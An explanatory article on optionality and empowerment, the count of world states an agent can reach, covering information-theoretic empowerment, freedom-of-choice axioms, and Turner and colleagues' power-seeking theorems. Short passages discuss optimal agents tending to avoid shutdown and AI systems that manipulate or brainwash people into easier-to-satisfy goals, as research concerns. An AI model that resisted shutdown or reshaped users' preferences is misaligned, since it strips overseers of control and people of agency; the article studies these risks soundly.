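# Optionality: measuring an agent's empowerment by the number of world states it can reach

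## What it means to count the states an agent can reach

Optionality is the number of world states an agent could bring about within a given time. Researchers in artificial life, robotics and AI safety use this count, and closely related measures, to assess how well placed an agent is when they do not know what it wants. A person in a locked room has very low optionality, but a key in their pocket would raise it, even if they never opened the door.

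### The locked room

Suppose the room opens onto a hall, and the hall opens onto a kitchen and a walled garden. Once a minute the person either stays put or walks into an adjoining place. The person is the *agent*, and each thing they can do in a minute is an *action*. A *state* is a description of the world at one moment, at a level of detail the modeller chooses. Here it records only where the person is and whether they have the key. The *horizon*, n, is the number of time steps the modeller looks ahead. The *reachable set* contains every state that some sequence of n actions can lead to from the present state, and optionality is the size of that set.

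Without the key, every sequence of actions ends in the room, so the reachable set has one member at any horizon. With the key, the person can be in either of two places after one minute (the room or the hall) and in any of four after two minutes. A third minute adds no new places because the house has only four.

These numbers depend on the modeller's choices as well as on the house. If the state also records whether the lamp in the room is on, and the prisoner can work the lamp, the prisoner's count doubles from one to two although the door is still locked. The count also depends on the horizon. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in their survey chapter *Empowerment* that at a horizon of one step, an agent in a locked room can score the same as an agent in an open field. Only a wall directly beside the agent blocks its first move, so walls further away don't affect the count.

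A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Suppose that in the room the key holder stays put with probability 0.9 and steps into the hall with probability 0.1, and that once in the hall they are equally likely to stay there, go back, enter the kitchen or enter the garden. After two minutes they will be in the room with probability 0.835, in the hall with probability 0.115, and in the kitchen or the garden with probability 0.025 each. Their optionality is still four, because it counts every state they could reach, however unlikely their policy makes it. Several of the measures that people loosely describe as "counting reachable states" differ in whether they depend on the policy.

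### Why the count usually comes in bits

Three light switches, each on or off, have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible settings. Researchers usually report the base-2 logarithm of such a count, measured in bits. This is the number of times 1 must be doubled to reach the count, so the switches give 3 bits. The logarithm is convenient because the counts for independent choices multiply, so their bits add. A person who has time both to set the three switches and to walk to any of four places can reach 8 × 4 = 32 states, which is 3 + 2 = 5 bits. Zero bits means that the agent can reach exactly one state.

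Switching from raw counts to bits never changes how individual counts rank, since more states always means more bits, but it can change which option has the higher average. Suppose a helper can either leave someone with five reachable states for certain, or toss a coin that leaves them with either sixteen or one. The coin toss has the higher average in raw counts, 8.5 states against 5, but the certain option has the higher average in bits, 2.32 against 2. Readers of an average over many runs of an experiment therefore need to know which scale it uses.

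### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Counting works well when each action has only one possible result. When results depend on chance, researchers use three quantities from information theory, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 to analyse messages sent over noisy lines.

*Entropy* is the average uncertainty about an outcome, in bits. A lamp that is on half the time has an entropy of 1 bit, while one that is on nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, because a guess of "on" is usually right. Entropy is at most the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes, and it reaches that maximum only when all the outcomes are equally likely. The homebody could be in any of four places after two minutes, so the maximum is 2 bits, but the entropy of their location is 0.84 bits because they are nearly always in the room.

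*Mutual information* is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a switch is set to on or off with equal probability, and a loose wire makes the lamp do the opposite one time in ten. An observer who has not seen the switch has 1 bit of uncertainty about the lamp. Seeing the switch reduces this to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information between switch and lamp is 0.53 bits. If the lamp flickered at random regardless of the switch, its entropy would still be 1 bit, but the mutual information would be zero. Entropy alone therefore cannot measure control, because it is the same whether the switch affects the lamp or not.

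*Channel capacity* is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the input can achieve. Suppose the wire has been repaired and the person leaves the switch on nine times in ten. The mutual information is then 0.47 bits. It would be 1 bit if they chose on and off equally often, and that is the maximum, so the capacity is 1 bit. Capacity depends only on the wiring, whereas mutual information also depends on how often the person chooses each position.

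### Where the idea comes from

This line of work began in 2005 with *Empowerment*, in which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire looked for a general-purpose utility function. A utility function scores situations as better or worse, and engineers usually have to design a new one for each task. The three researchers wanted one that would apply to any organism or robot and need only local knowledge. One of their models was the board game Othello, whose players had made a breakthrough in strategy by attending to "mobility", the number of moves open to a player, which is better when higher, other things equal. They saw the same pattern in bacteria, chimpanzees and people, which can do more when they have more sugar around them, higher standing in their group or more money in the bank, respectively.

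Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv decided against generalising mobility by counting actions, because different actions can have the same result and the same action can have different results on different occasions. According to *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, their second paper of that year, an agent with a hundred actions has no control if the results all look the same to it, while an agent that can reliably force the world into either of two states it can tell apart has "two futures to choose from".

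That still leaves the problem of when two results count as different. Turning a page with the left hand or the right leaves the book open at the same place, but the two movements feel different. Klyubin and colleagues counted only differences that the agent itself perceives. If a patient can make a particular neuron fire but never perceives any effect, the firing adds nothing to the patient's score, even if a neurosurgeon can observe it. They then treated the agent as the sender of a message and its own later sensations as the receiver, and defined *empowerment* as the capacity of the channel between the two. This measure doesn't depend on what the agent actually does with its body, so *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) compares the procedure to taking out the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains.

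The most familiar illustration of this idea is the survey chapter's question of whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say it is, even with no bottle of wine in sight, and they don't reach that answer by playing out their lives with and without a corkscrew and comparing the results. Salge and colleagues take this as evidence that people rely on some simpler internal measure, and they think the preference for being rich over poor, healthy over sick and free over imprisoned has the same source. They call the common element "preparedness". They propose empowerment as a stand-in for preparedness, and preparedness as a stand-in for an organism's future fitness. Both steps are hypotheses, and they acknowledge that the work up to then did not conclusively establish them.

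In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning Without External Rewards* (preprint July 2021, ICLR 2022), Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques train one agent, the *helper*, to widen the options of another, the *leader*, without telling the helper the leader's goal. The helper might hold a door open, for example. Computing the leader's empowerment would require knowing all its possible actions and having a simulator to try them in, but Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted a helper that could learn by watching. They therefore proposed three measures of the leader's "choice" that an observer can estimate. *Discrete choice* is the number of states the leader may reach, *entropic choice* is the entropy over those states, and *immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's next action.

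### How the count got its name

*Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* (2023) was an anonymous submission to the Agency Challenge, a research sprint that Catalin Mitelut and Esben Kran organised in September 2023. It begins by noting that an agent's empowerment can be formalised as "how many states of the world it can achieve", a measure it calls "optionality". It credits this formulation to both Franzmeyer's group and Salge's, but gives the wrong year, 2020, for Franzmeyer's. The paper names the measure mainly to criticise it, and the rest of the short text argues for a replacement.

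The name is a handy but loose summary of the two bodies of work, and it is exact only in special cases. Salge's measure is a channel capacity, which equals the logarithm of the number of reachable states when the world is discrete and deterministic and the agent can sense the differences between those states. If the lock on the door jammed at random, the key holder could still end up in any of four places, but the capacity would drop below 2 bits because they could no longer be sure of reaching the place they chose.

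Discrete choice is the only one of Franzmeyer's three measures that counts states, and it counts only those the leader may reach *under its own policy*. It equals optionality if the policy gives every available action a nonzero probability. But if the leader's policy is never to leave the room, its discrete choice is one, whether or not it has a key. The other two measures are entropies, so they fall when the leader acts more predictably.

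The distinction between what an agent could do and what it does also appears in the literature on empowerment. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) say that a hiker who climbs to a peak with many trails leading down and stays there is in control, while one who sets off down a trail is exerting control. They call the original capacity "potential empowerment" and use "effective empowerment" for the mutual information that a particular way of behaving achieves. They warn that recent work does not always distinguish the two.

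The measures below are for the homebody with the key, at a horizon of two minutes. They assume that the person can sense where they are and that the door works.

| Measure | What it depends on | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Optionality | What the person could do | 4 states (2 bits) |
| Empowerment | What the person could do and then sense | 2 bits |
| Discrete choice | Which places the person's policy may lead to | 4 states (2 bits) |
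| Effective empowerment | The person's policy, and what they then sense | 0.84 bits |
| Entropic choice | How evenly the policy spreads over places | 0.84 bits |
| Immediate choice | How evenly the policy spreads over next actions | 0.47 bits |

All six numbers describe the same person in the same house. If a paper reports that some intervention "doubled the agent's options", any of the six could be the number that doubled, and a change in habits alone would be enough to change the last three.

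### Empowerment in the everyday sense

Outside this literature, "empowerment" means something else, and the difference is easy to miss in a discussion of AI and human power. In *Resources, Agency, Achievements*, a paper on measuring women's empowerment, Kabeer (1999) describes it as the process by which people who have been denied the ability to make strategic life choices gain that ability. In *Empowerment*, a World Bank paper on poverty, Alsop (2005) uses the word to mean increasing people's "capacity to make purposive choice" and to turn that choice into the results they want. Both accounts concern a change in people's lives, and in both it matters which choices people gain.

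Technical empowerment scores a single situation without considering goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) contrasts it with measures built on *attainment capability*, the probability, possibly discounted for delay, that a person would reach a given goal if they pursued it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) adds that channel capacity ignores the limits on what real people can work out and offers no way to combine several people's scores. The two senses of empowerment can differ widely. If the locked room had ten independent light switches whose settings counted as part of the state, the prisoner could reach 1,024 states in ten minutes, or 10 bits, compared with 2 bits for the key holder in a house without switches. Kabeer and Alsop seem unlikely to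 call the prisoner more empowered.

The sprint that produced the word "optionality" was more broadly concerned with agency preservation, which means protecting people's long-term ability to choose and bring about their own futures. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) proposes agency preservation as a standard for safe AI and defines agency as the future availability of options and freedoms that lead to well-being.

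## Reasons to count options when an agent's goals are unknown

Despite cases like the prisoner with ten light switches, researchers have several reasons to start by counting reachable states when they don't know an agent's goals. The reasons come from probability, economics, the theory of optimal agents, and concern about AI systems that change people's goals. Most of these reasons support something weaker than counting.

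### The chance that an unknown goal is within reach

Suppose an agent wants to bring about one particular state, and an observer who knows nothing about the goal treats each of the N possible states as equally likely to be it. If the agent can reach k of those states, the observer assigns probability k/N to its success.

Goals are rarely all-or-nothing, so suppose instead that each state has some value to the agent between 0 and 1. The observer treats the values as independent draws, with every number in that range equally likely. The agent knows the values and goes to the best of the k states it can reach. The best value is below x only if all k values are, which has probability x^k, so it exceeds x with probability 1 − x^k. Since the values lie between 0 and 1, the average of the best value is the integral of 1 − x^k from 0 to 1, which is k/(k + 1).

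| States within reach (k) | Chance that the goal is among them, if N = 20 | Average value of the best one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 15% | 0.75 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.91 |

In the middle column, each additional state adds the same amount. In the last column, the second and third states together add 0.25, while the next seven add only 0.16.

The two calculations always rank two fixed sets the same way, but they can rank gambles differently. In the earlier choice between five reachable states for certain and a coin toss between sixteen and one, the toss is better if the goal is a single state, because it gives an average chance of 8.5/N against 5/N. If the agent takes the best of several values, the certain five are better, at 0.83 against 0.72. Someone who averages raw counts over many runs is therefore making an assumption about goals, perhaps unintentionally.

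Both calculations treat all states alike, so they go wrong when states differ. If there is a 60% chance that the goal is the garden, an agent that can reach only the garden does better than one that can reach every other state. Similarly, ten states whose values range from 0 to 0.5 offer an average best value of 0.45, which is less than the average of 0.5 from a single state whose value ranges from 0 to 1.

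The benefit of having more options also depends on how their values are correlated. If ten states are near-duplicates that share one value, the best of them averages 0.5, the same as a single state. If they form two groups of five with one value per group, the best averages 0.67. Negative correlation helps the agent. If the values of two states always sum to 1, the better one averages 0.75, the same as the best of three unrelated states.

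The agent must also be able to tell which state is best and go there. An agent that picks at random averages 0.5 no matter how many options it has.

### Preference for flexibility

Economists study a similar problem without assuming that every option is equally promising. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, considered a person who chooses a set of options now and picks one option from it later. Someone who is sure of their future tastes should care only about the best option in each set, so combining two sets should be no better for them than having the better of the two. Kreps allowed the combined set to be strictly better than either. He required only that a set be at least as good as any of its subsets, and that options that add nothing to a set also add nothing to any larger set containing it.

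Kreps proved that a person with consistent preferences of this kind chooses as if they had in mind a list of tastes they might turn out to have. They score a set A by finding its best option under each taste and adding up the values:

V(A) = Σₛ max U(a, s)

Here s runs over the possible tastes, the maximum is over the options a in A, and U(a, s) is the value of option a to someone with taste s.

Suppose the key holder thinks that tomorrow they will want to be either in the garden or in the kitchen, with equal probability, and nowhere else. A set of reachable places scores ½ for each of these two places it contains. The garden or the kitchen alone scores ½, and the two together score 1. The room, the hall and the garden together score only ½, although that set contains three places.

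Kreps's result therefore supports a rule against removing options. It supports ranking sets by size only if the list of tastes treats every option alike, because the score then depends only on the number of options. Even the rule against removing options does not fit everyone, such as someone who would rather not have biscuits in the house.

In *Notes on Effective Freedom* (2010), the economist James Foster shows how the ranking of option sets depends on what the observer knows about a person's preferences. He starts with the preference orders the person might have. A set covers an option if, under every one of those orders, it contains something at least as good, and its score is the number of options it covers. If everyone knows that the person prefers the garden to the kitchen, the kitchen to the hall and the hall to the room, then the kitchen alone covers three places, while the room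 and hall together cover only two. If every order is possible, a set covers only its own members, so its score is the plain count. Plain counting is therefore the extreme case in which the observer can't rule out any preference order, and few helpers know so little about the people they help.

### Three conditions that force a count

A count can also be defended without any mention of what the agent might want. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, looked for ways of ranking finite sets of options by the freedom they offer. They imposed three conditions:

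- *Indifference between no-choice situations:* any two sets with one option each offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
- *Strict monotonicity:* two different options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- *Independence:* adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom, and neither does removing an option that they share.

They proved that only one transitive ranking meets all three conditions, and it is the ranking by number of options. (A ranking is transitive if A ranks at least as high as C whenever A ranks at least as high as B and B at least as high as C.)

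The proof swaps one option at a time. By indifference, the room alone ties with the garden alone. By independence, adding the kitchen to both preserves the tie. The same holds for any number of shared options, so replacing one member of a set with an option outside it never changes the set's rank. A series of such swaps can turn any set into any other set of the same size, so sets of equal size always tie. By monotonicity, the room and hall together rank above the room alone. Adding the kitchen to both sides preserves that order, so three options rank above two. In the same way, every further option raises a set's rank, so a larger set ranks above any smaller one, even if they have no members in common.

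The theorem only ranks sets of options. It ranks four options above three, but it doesn't define "twice as free" or give a reason to prefer bits to raw counts. It also assumes that the person can get whichever option they choose, which is false when a lock jams at random.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves doubted the result. They call it "the naive principle of simply counting" in their summary, and they thought the main problem was independence, which ignores how similar the options are. Suppose the garden has a bench at each end. The kitchen alone ties with the east bench alone. If the west bench is added to both, independence requires another tie, between a choice of kitchen or bench and a choice of two benches. Most people would say that the first choice is wider.

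Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, worked out what happens when either of the doubtful conditions is dropped. One of her replacements for independence treats options as points in space. A new option adds freedom only if it lies outside the region that the existing options span, so a third bench between the other two adds none.

She objects to indifference because some single options are much worse than others. One might guarantee food and basic liberties while another means starvation and severe restrictions. Amartya Sen also rejects this condition, because it ignores what the person prefers. Without it, one can give each option a positive weight and rank sets by total weight. If the decent life has weight 5 and each miserable one has weight 1, the decent life alone outranks any three miserable ones. Every such weighting satisfies monotonicity and independence. Klemisch-Ahlert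 showed that all rankings of this kind agree on how to compare two sets only when one contains the other. Kreps reached a similar conclusion by a different route.

The theorem's most useful consequence for judging an application is that anyone who ranks situations by the number of reachable states alone has accepted all three conditions. They should therefore be prepared to say that the states in their model are about equally worth having and about equally different from one another.

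### What most reward functions favour

*Instrumental convergence* is the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying alive and gathering resources. Researchers usually raise it as a warning about AI, but Franzmeyer and colleagues use it to suggest how a helper could assist another agent, the leader, without knowing its goal. They speculate that the ability to reach many future states is among the most general intermediate goals. If so, a helper that gives the leader more options will probably serve the leader's goal, though they accept that this could fail in the worst case.

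For theoretical support they rely on Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, who treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. A goal in this setting is a *reward function* R, which assigns a number to every state. The *discount rate* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward by γ for each step of delay, so an agent with γ near 1 is patient. An *optimal* policy collects the largest possible discounted total, and V*(s) is the total it collects starting from state s. Turner and colleagues define

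POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

with the average taken over a range of reward functions. They subtract R(s), the reward for the present state, because the agent has no control over where it already is. The factor in front converts a total into an average reward per step.

Suppose the rewards are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. An agent that can step into any of k states and stay there then has a POWER of k/(k + 1). This is 4/5 for the key holder standing in the hall, who has four states to choose from, and 1/2 for the prisoner, who has one. Since k/(k + 1) rises with k, POWER and the count rank situations identically in simple cases.

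POWER depends on how long an agent can stay in each place it can reach, which a count of reachable places leaves out. Turner and colleagues compare two cases in which an agent can reach two places. In the first, it can stay in either place, and in the second, it has to leave one of them after every visit. For a very patient agent, POWER is 2/3 in the first case and 7/12 in the second.

Turner and colleagues also fault technical empowerment, and by extension the count, for measuring options at only a single moment. Consider a journey with a choice of two stops and then two destinations. In one version the stop determines the destination, and in the other the traveller chooses them separately. The traveller could be in either of two places at each moment, so the count is always two in both versions. But with the same random rewards and no discounting, the best journey is worth 1.23 on average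 in the first version and 1.33 in the second. Lengthening the horizon doesn't always help either, as they also give an example in which empowerment alternates forever between odd and even horizons and never converges.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves theorems about what optimal agents do. In a simple illustration, an agent chooses between two doors. The left door leads to a cellar it can never leave. The right door leads to a landing, from which it can settle permanently in either the attic or the study. The agent is very patient, so only the reward in the room where it ends up matters. Three different rewards can be assigned to the three rooms in six ways. In two of these, the cellar has the highest reward and the agent goes left. In the other four, the attic or the study has the highest reward and the agent goes right.

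Turner and colleagues define what it means for "most" reward functions to favour keeping options open. They take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards among the states. "Most" favour an action if at least as many reassignments strictly favour it as strictly oppose it. The proof takes each reassignment that makes the left door better and swaps the rewards of the cellar and the study, which makes the right door better. No two reassignments become the same one after the swap, so at least as many favour the right door as the left. The attic adds further reassignments that favour the right door, so the right door is better in strictly more of them.

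The pairing works only if every future behind the left door has a counterpart behind the right one. Turner and colleagues require the futures behind the right door to contain a copy of those behind the left, after swapping some states in pairs. A future here records how often the agent visits each state under a given policy, with later visits discounted. For very patient agents, only the long-run patterns need to match, which is an easier condition to meet. This version covers many cases of shutdown. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, while a running agent could usually end up in many different states, so most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown.

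Franzmeyer and colleagues describe the copy condition but omit it from their conclusion, which is that an optimal agent will choose the action whose set of future states contains more states. (Their preceding sentence also swaps the two actions, apparently by mistake.) Having more states is not enough to guarantee that choice. Suppose the left door opens onto ten separate staircases that all lead down to the same cellar, and nobody can linger on the stairs or the landing. After two minutes, a person who went left could be on any of ten staircases, while a person who went right could be in either of two rooms. The left side also has far more states in total. A very patient agent still goes right under two-thirds of the reassignments, because all ten staircases end in the same cellar.

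Counting is enough in one special case. If each door leads only to places where the agent can stay permanently, and the doors differ in nothing else, then the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one. A count is therefore a reasonable substitute for the theorem's condition when the horizon is long enough to exclude temporary states. In the staircase example, the counts at three minutes are one and two, which is the correct order.

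"Will choose" is also too strong, because the theorem covers most but not all reward functions. Franzmeyer and colleagues say so in their next paragraph.

A harder problem is whether a helper can learn anything about a particular person from the theorem. It gives equal weight to every reassignment of rewards, including those under which someone most wants to be in the cellar. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't choose reward functions at random, and people's goals aren't random either. The theorems also assume that the world is finite and that the agent observes it fully and acts optimally, although the researchers expect the main conclusions to hold more widely.

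Even an ideal agent may have good reason to give up options. In one example, one action keeps three final states open, while another keeps only two of the three but reaches them more directly. When rewards are drawn uniformly, the first action leads to higher POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but it is optimal only a third of the time, when the extra state is the best one. The agent knows its own goal, so it has no use for options it won't take. A helper who doesn't know that goal has a reason to keep all three states open.

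### When AI systems can change what people want

So far the agent's goal has been unknown but fixed. Mitelut and colleagues consider goals that change. Much of AI safety research aims to build systems that do what people intend, and they think it usually treats those intentions as unaffected by the system. They instead describe a loop in which an AI system's actions affect people's intentions, which in turn affect how people judge the system's next actions.

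A system in that loop that tries to maximise people's approval can either solve their problems better or make people easier to satisfy. Mitelut and colleagues argue that the second option becomes more attractive as problems get harder, because people with simpler and more predictable goals are easier to please. They doubt that people would notice their goals being changed. According to one prominent theory in neuroscience, the brain predicts the result of an action, compares it with what happens, and produces a feeling of control when the two match. This feeling helps people tell whether they moved their own arm, but not whether somebody else made them want to move it.

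Mitelut and colleagues argue that agency has to be a separate objective with its own evaluation, even if a person who asks an AI system to cure cancer is also implicitly asking it not to strip people of their agency. They reason that a system trained only on human judgements will miss harms that people fail to see.

A count of reachable states suits that role because it doesn't refer to what the person wants. Suppose an assistant persuades the key holder that the room is the best place to be, and then takes the key. The person wants to stay in the room and does stay, so a measure of satisfied intentions stays at its maximum. But the count of reachable states falls from four to one when the assistant takes the key.

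The same feature keeps the count from detecting the persuasion. If the assistant has talked someone out of ever leaving, they still score four as long as they hold the key. Franzmeyer's discrete choice would fall to one, since it follows the person's actual policy. But it would also fall to one if the person had freely decided to stay in, so neither measure distinguishes manipulation from a change of mind.

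Mitelut and colleagues want people to have "preferably many" options, but their formula adds up a value for each available goal rather than simply counting the goals. Each value combines the goal's contribution to long-term well-being with the person's ability to achieve it. A further factor penalises any goal whose value falls, so a large gain on one goal does not necessarily make up for the loss of another. The sum would equal the number of achievable goals if each of them had a value of one and every other goal had a value of zero.

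Mitelut and colleagues' measure can distinguish control over a light switch from control over a career, which a count of reachable states cannot, but it requires somebody to judge what is good for people. They expect AI systems to do more and more of this judging, which brings back some of the dependence on the system's influence that they set out to escape. This is probably the best reason to keep a simple count alongside a richer measure, even if the count is crude.

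They also make the stronger claim that systems which follow human intent will necessarily converge on depleting human agency, and they illustrate it with simple simulations. The case for a separate measure needs only the weaker claim that such systems could influence what people want.

### Cannell's case for empowerment as the main goal

Jacob Cannell argues in the LessWrong post *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) that a safe AI does not need a detailed model of human values, because "It simply needs to empower us." Cannell's argument starts from instrumental convergence, the claim that over a long enough horizon, the best plans for almost all reasonable goals begin in the same way, by gaining knowledge, health, wealth and influence. On this view, an AI that pursued these things on people's behalf would be doing what they would want done, whatever their final goals.

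Cannell also makes an argument about feasibility, in which at least one of four claims must be true: instrumental convergence fails in realistic environments, approximate empowerment is useless as a motive for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AGI will not model itself and others, or the difference between a selfish AGI and an altruistic one is whose empowerment it maximises. Cannell finds the first three hard to believe. If the fourth is true, most technical obstacles to building an AI that empowers people are equally obstacles to building one that empowers itself. Cannell treats Franzmeyer's experiments as an early test of the idea.

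Under Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises for it. Cannell considers empowerment unusually safe from this because different goals converge on it. Cannell also thinks the values that diverge most from empowerment are the most likely to drift over time, so an AI that locked them in could do more harm than one that ignored them.

That is a much stronger claim than Turner and colleagues prove. They compare pairs of actions and show that the one with more varied futures is best under at least half of the reward assignments. In the example with the two doors, going right is best under four of the six assignments, but the attic is best under two of those and the study under the other two. The same action is best under all four only until the agent has to choose a room. An AI that kept every option open would never let anyone settle in either room, and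 one commenter on the post worried that it would want people to accumulate resources and never spend them.

Cannell partly concedes this, suggesting in replies to comments that an AI use learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term, which accounts for the "almost" in the title. Cannell also recognises that some states are technically available to an agent but unlikely to be reached. For example, some sequence of keystrokes would give any reader control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, and a naive measure would count that money as already theirs. Turner and colleagues make a similar point about lottery tickets: some policy has the reader choosing the winning one, but it seems wrong to say that the reader has the power to win. They propose computing POWER from the best policy the agent actually knows about, while Cannell proposes considering only states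 that the agent is likely to be able to reach.

Another objection from the comments concerns changeable goals. An AI could spend Monday gathering resources to give a person on Tuesday, or it could spend Monday brainwashing the person into becoming better at acquiring resources from Tuesday onwards. Both plans leave the person with more power for the rest of their life. Cannell replies that an AI more capable than people would find it more effective to generate the wealth itself. That may be true, but the person's safety from brainwashing then depends on which plan is more effective, since both would score well on a measure of later options.

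## Counting reachable states in a world without chance

Optionality is easiest to compute in a deterministic world, where each action in each state has exactly one result. Much early research on empowerment used such worlds, usually square grids with walls, where anyone can check the answers by hand. In these worlds, empowerment in the technical sense is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach and tell apart.

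### How to compute the count

The calculation has five steps:

1. Decide what a state records. Two situations that differ only in something the state leaves out count as one.
2. List the actions, and work out which state each action leads to from each state.
3. Choose the horizon, n.
4. List the reachable states by *breadth-first search*. Start a list with the present state, add every state one action away from it, then every new state one action away from those, and continue for n rounds. Skip any state that is already on the list.
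5. Count the states on the list and take the base-2 logarithm.

Klyubin and colleagues apply this measure to an agent on an infinite square grid. At each step it can move to one of the four adjacent cells or stay put, and the state records only its position. Round t of the search adds 4t cells, so after n rounds the list has 2n² + 2n + 1 cells, including the starting cell. At a horizon of five, the agent can reach 61 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 61 ≈ 5.93 bits.

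Walls reduce the number of cells an agent can reach. In the middle of a long corridor, each round adds only one cell in each direction, so five steps give 11 cells, or 3.46 bits. At the dead end of the corridor, each round adds a single cell, so five steps give 6 cells, or 2.58 bits.

The search is much quicker than trying every sequence of actions. Five actions over five steps make 3,125 sequences, but the search looks up only 205 moves, five from each of the 41 cells within four steps of the start. At a horizon of ten there are almost ten million sequences, and the search looks up 905 moves. It can skip so many because sequences that arrive in the same state at the same time can reach the same states afterwards, so it only needs to continue from one of them. In worlds with too many states to list, researchers have to estimate the count.

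One of two easy mistakes in step 4 concerns the horizon. The search finds every state the agent can reach in *at most* n steps, but the reachable set is defined as the states it can reach in *exactly* n. These are the same if the agent can always stay put. If it can't, an agent on a grid has to alternate between black and white squares, as on a chessboard, so after exactly five moves it can be in only 36 of the 61 cells it can reach in at most five. The search finds the correct set if each round lists every state one action away from the previous round's states, including states seen before, and only the final round is counted.

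The other mistake is to merge states that have different futures. Suppose the key to the locked room is lying on the floor. Picking it up leaves the person in the same place, so a search that identifies states by place alone would treat the new state as a repeat and never find the way out. The search has to keep track of everything that affects the results of later actions, even if the final count ignores some of it.

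The modeller can ignore details of the final state. Csaky (2026) states in *Prediction and Empowerment* that, for any chosen description of the final state, empowerment over that description is the base-2 logarithm of the number of values the agent can give it. If the description is only "indoors or outdoors", the key holder can bring about two values and scores 1 bit. But the starting situation must include everything that influences the result. If the modeller doesn't know whether the lock is jammed, the same action can have two results in the calculation, and a simple count no longer gives the capacity.

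### Why channel capacity reduces to a count

Let A be the sequence of n actions and S the state the agent senses afterwards. The mutual information between them is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

where H(S) is the entropy of the final state and H(S | A) is the entropy that remains once the sequence is known. In a deterministic world the sequence settles the final state, so H(S | A) is zero and the mutual information is just H(S). Channel capacity is therefore the largest entropy of final states that any way of choosing sequences can produce.

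If the agent can reach k states, the entropy of the final state is at most log₂ k, with equality only when all k states are equally likely. The agent can make them equally likely by picking one action sequence that leads to each state and choosing among those k sequences with equal probability. The capacity is therefore exactly log₂ k. Salge and colleagues derive this result in their survey chapter, and Ji and colleagues restate the proof, making explicit the choice of one sequence per state.

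Choosing among *all* sequences with equal probability would not achieve the capacity. On the open grid at a horizon of two, five of the 25 sequences end where they began, while only one leads to each of the four furthest cells, so the entropy of the final position is 3.54 bits, below the capacity of log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, warn that equally likely actions will almost never produce equally likely results. Letting an agent act at random and measuring the entropy of where it ends up will therefore usually underestimate its empowerment.

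The derivation in the survey chapter contains a misprint. It defines the reachable states as those with p(s | a) ≥ 0 for some action a, but the sign should be >, as in the 2014 article. Every probability is at least zero, so the misprinted definition would include every state in the world, and all agents would score the same.

An agent that maximises its empowerment in a deterministic environment therefore heads for the state from which it can reach the most future states in a set number of actions (Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues, 2018, *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*).

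Readers can quickly check a published score for a deterministic world, because 2 raised to the power of the score must be a whole number.

### A maze

Klyubin and colleagues computed empowerment for every cell of a 10-by-10 maze. The agent had the same five actions, and the state was again its position. They published the lowest and highest scores at four horizons. The table converts those scores back into numbers of reachable cells and adds a horizon of 100, which the survey chapter discusses.

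| Horizon | Fewest cells | Most cells | Difference in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 3 | 13 | 2.12 |
| 5 | 11 | 46 | 2.06 |
| 10 | about 23 | 85 | 1.91 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The entry "about 23" comes from a published score of 4.50 bits, which fails the whole-number check because 2 to the power 4.5 is 22.6. The score for 23 cells would be 4.52, so the published score is probably rounded.

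The five-step scores run from 3.46 to 5.52 bits. From the best-placed cell, the agent can reach three-quarters as many cells as it could in an open field, while from the worst-placed it can reach 11, as many as from the middle of a long corridor. The maze has dead ends, since the lowest one-step score is two cells (staying put and the only way out). But an unbranched dead end at least five steps long would have a five-step score of only six cells, so every dead end in this maze must soon lead to a junction or a wider space.

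### What the state includes

The same researchers showed how much the choice of state matters by putting a box in the middle of the endless grid. In two of their four experiments the box was fixed, and in the other two the agent could push it by walking into it. The agent perceived the box's position in only one experiment of each pair.

In a smaller case, the agent stands just west of the box and looks two steps ahead. On an empty grid it could reach 13 cells. If the box is fixed, the agent can't reach the box's cell or the one behind it, which leaves 11. If it can push the box, it can reach all 13 again, and it can reach three of them with the box either moved or unmoved. One is its starting cell, where it ends up if it stays still for two steps or if it steps east, pushing the box, and then steps back. The other two are the cells directly north and south of the box's original position.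 An agent that perceives the box can therefore bring about 13 + 3 = 16 distinguishable results, while one that doesn't perceive it has only 13.

| Box | Does the agent perceive it? | Two steps ahead, standing beside the box | Five steps ahead, range over the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushable | Yes | 16 states (4 bits) | 61 to 221 states (5.93 to 7.79 bits) |
| Pushable | No | 13 states (3.70 bits) | 61 states everywhere (5.93 bits) |
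| Fixed | Yes or no | 11 states (3.46 bits) | 58 to 61 states (5.86 to 5.93 bits) |

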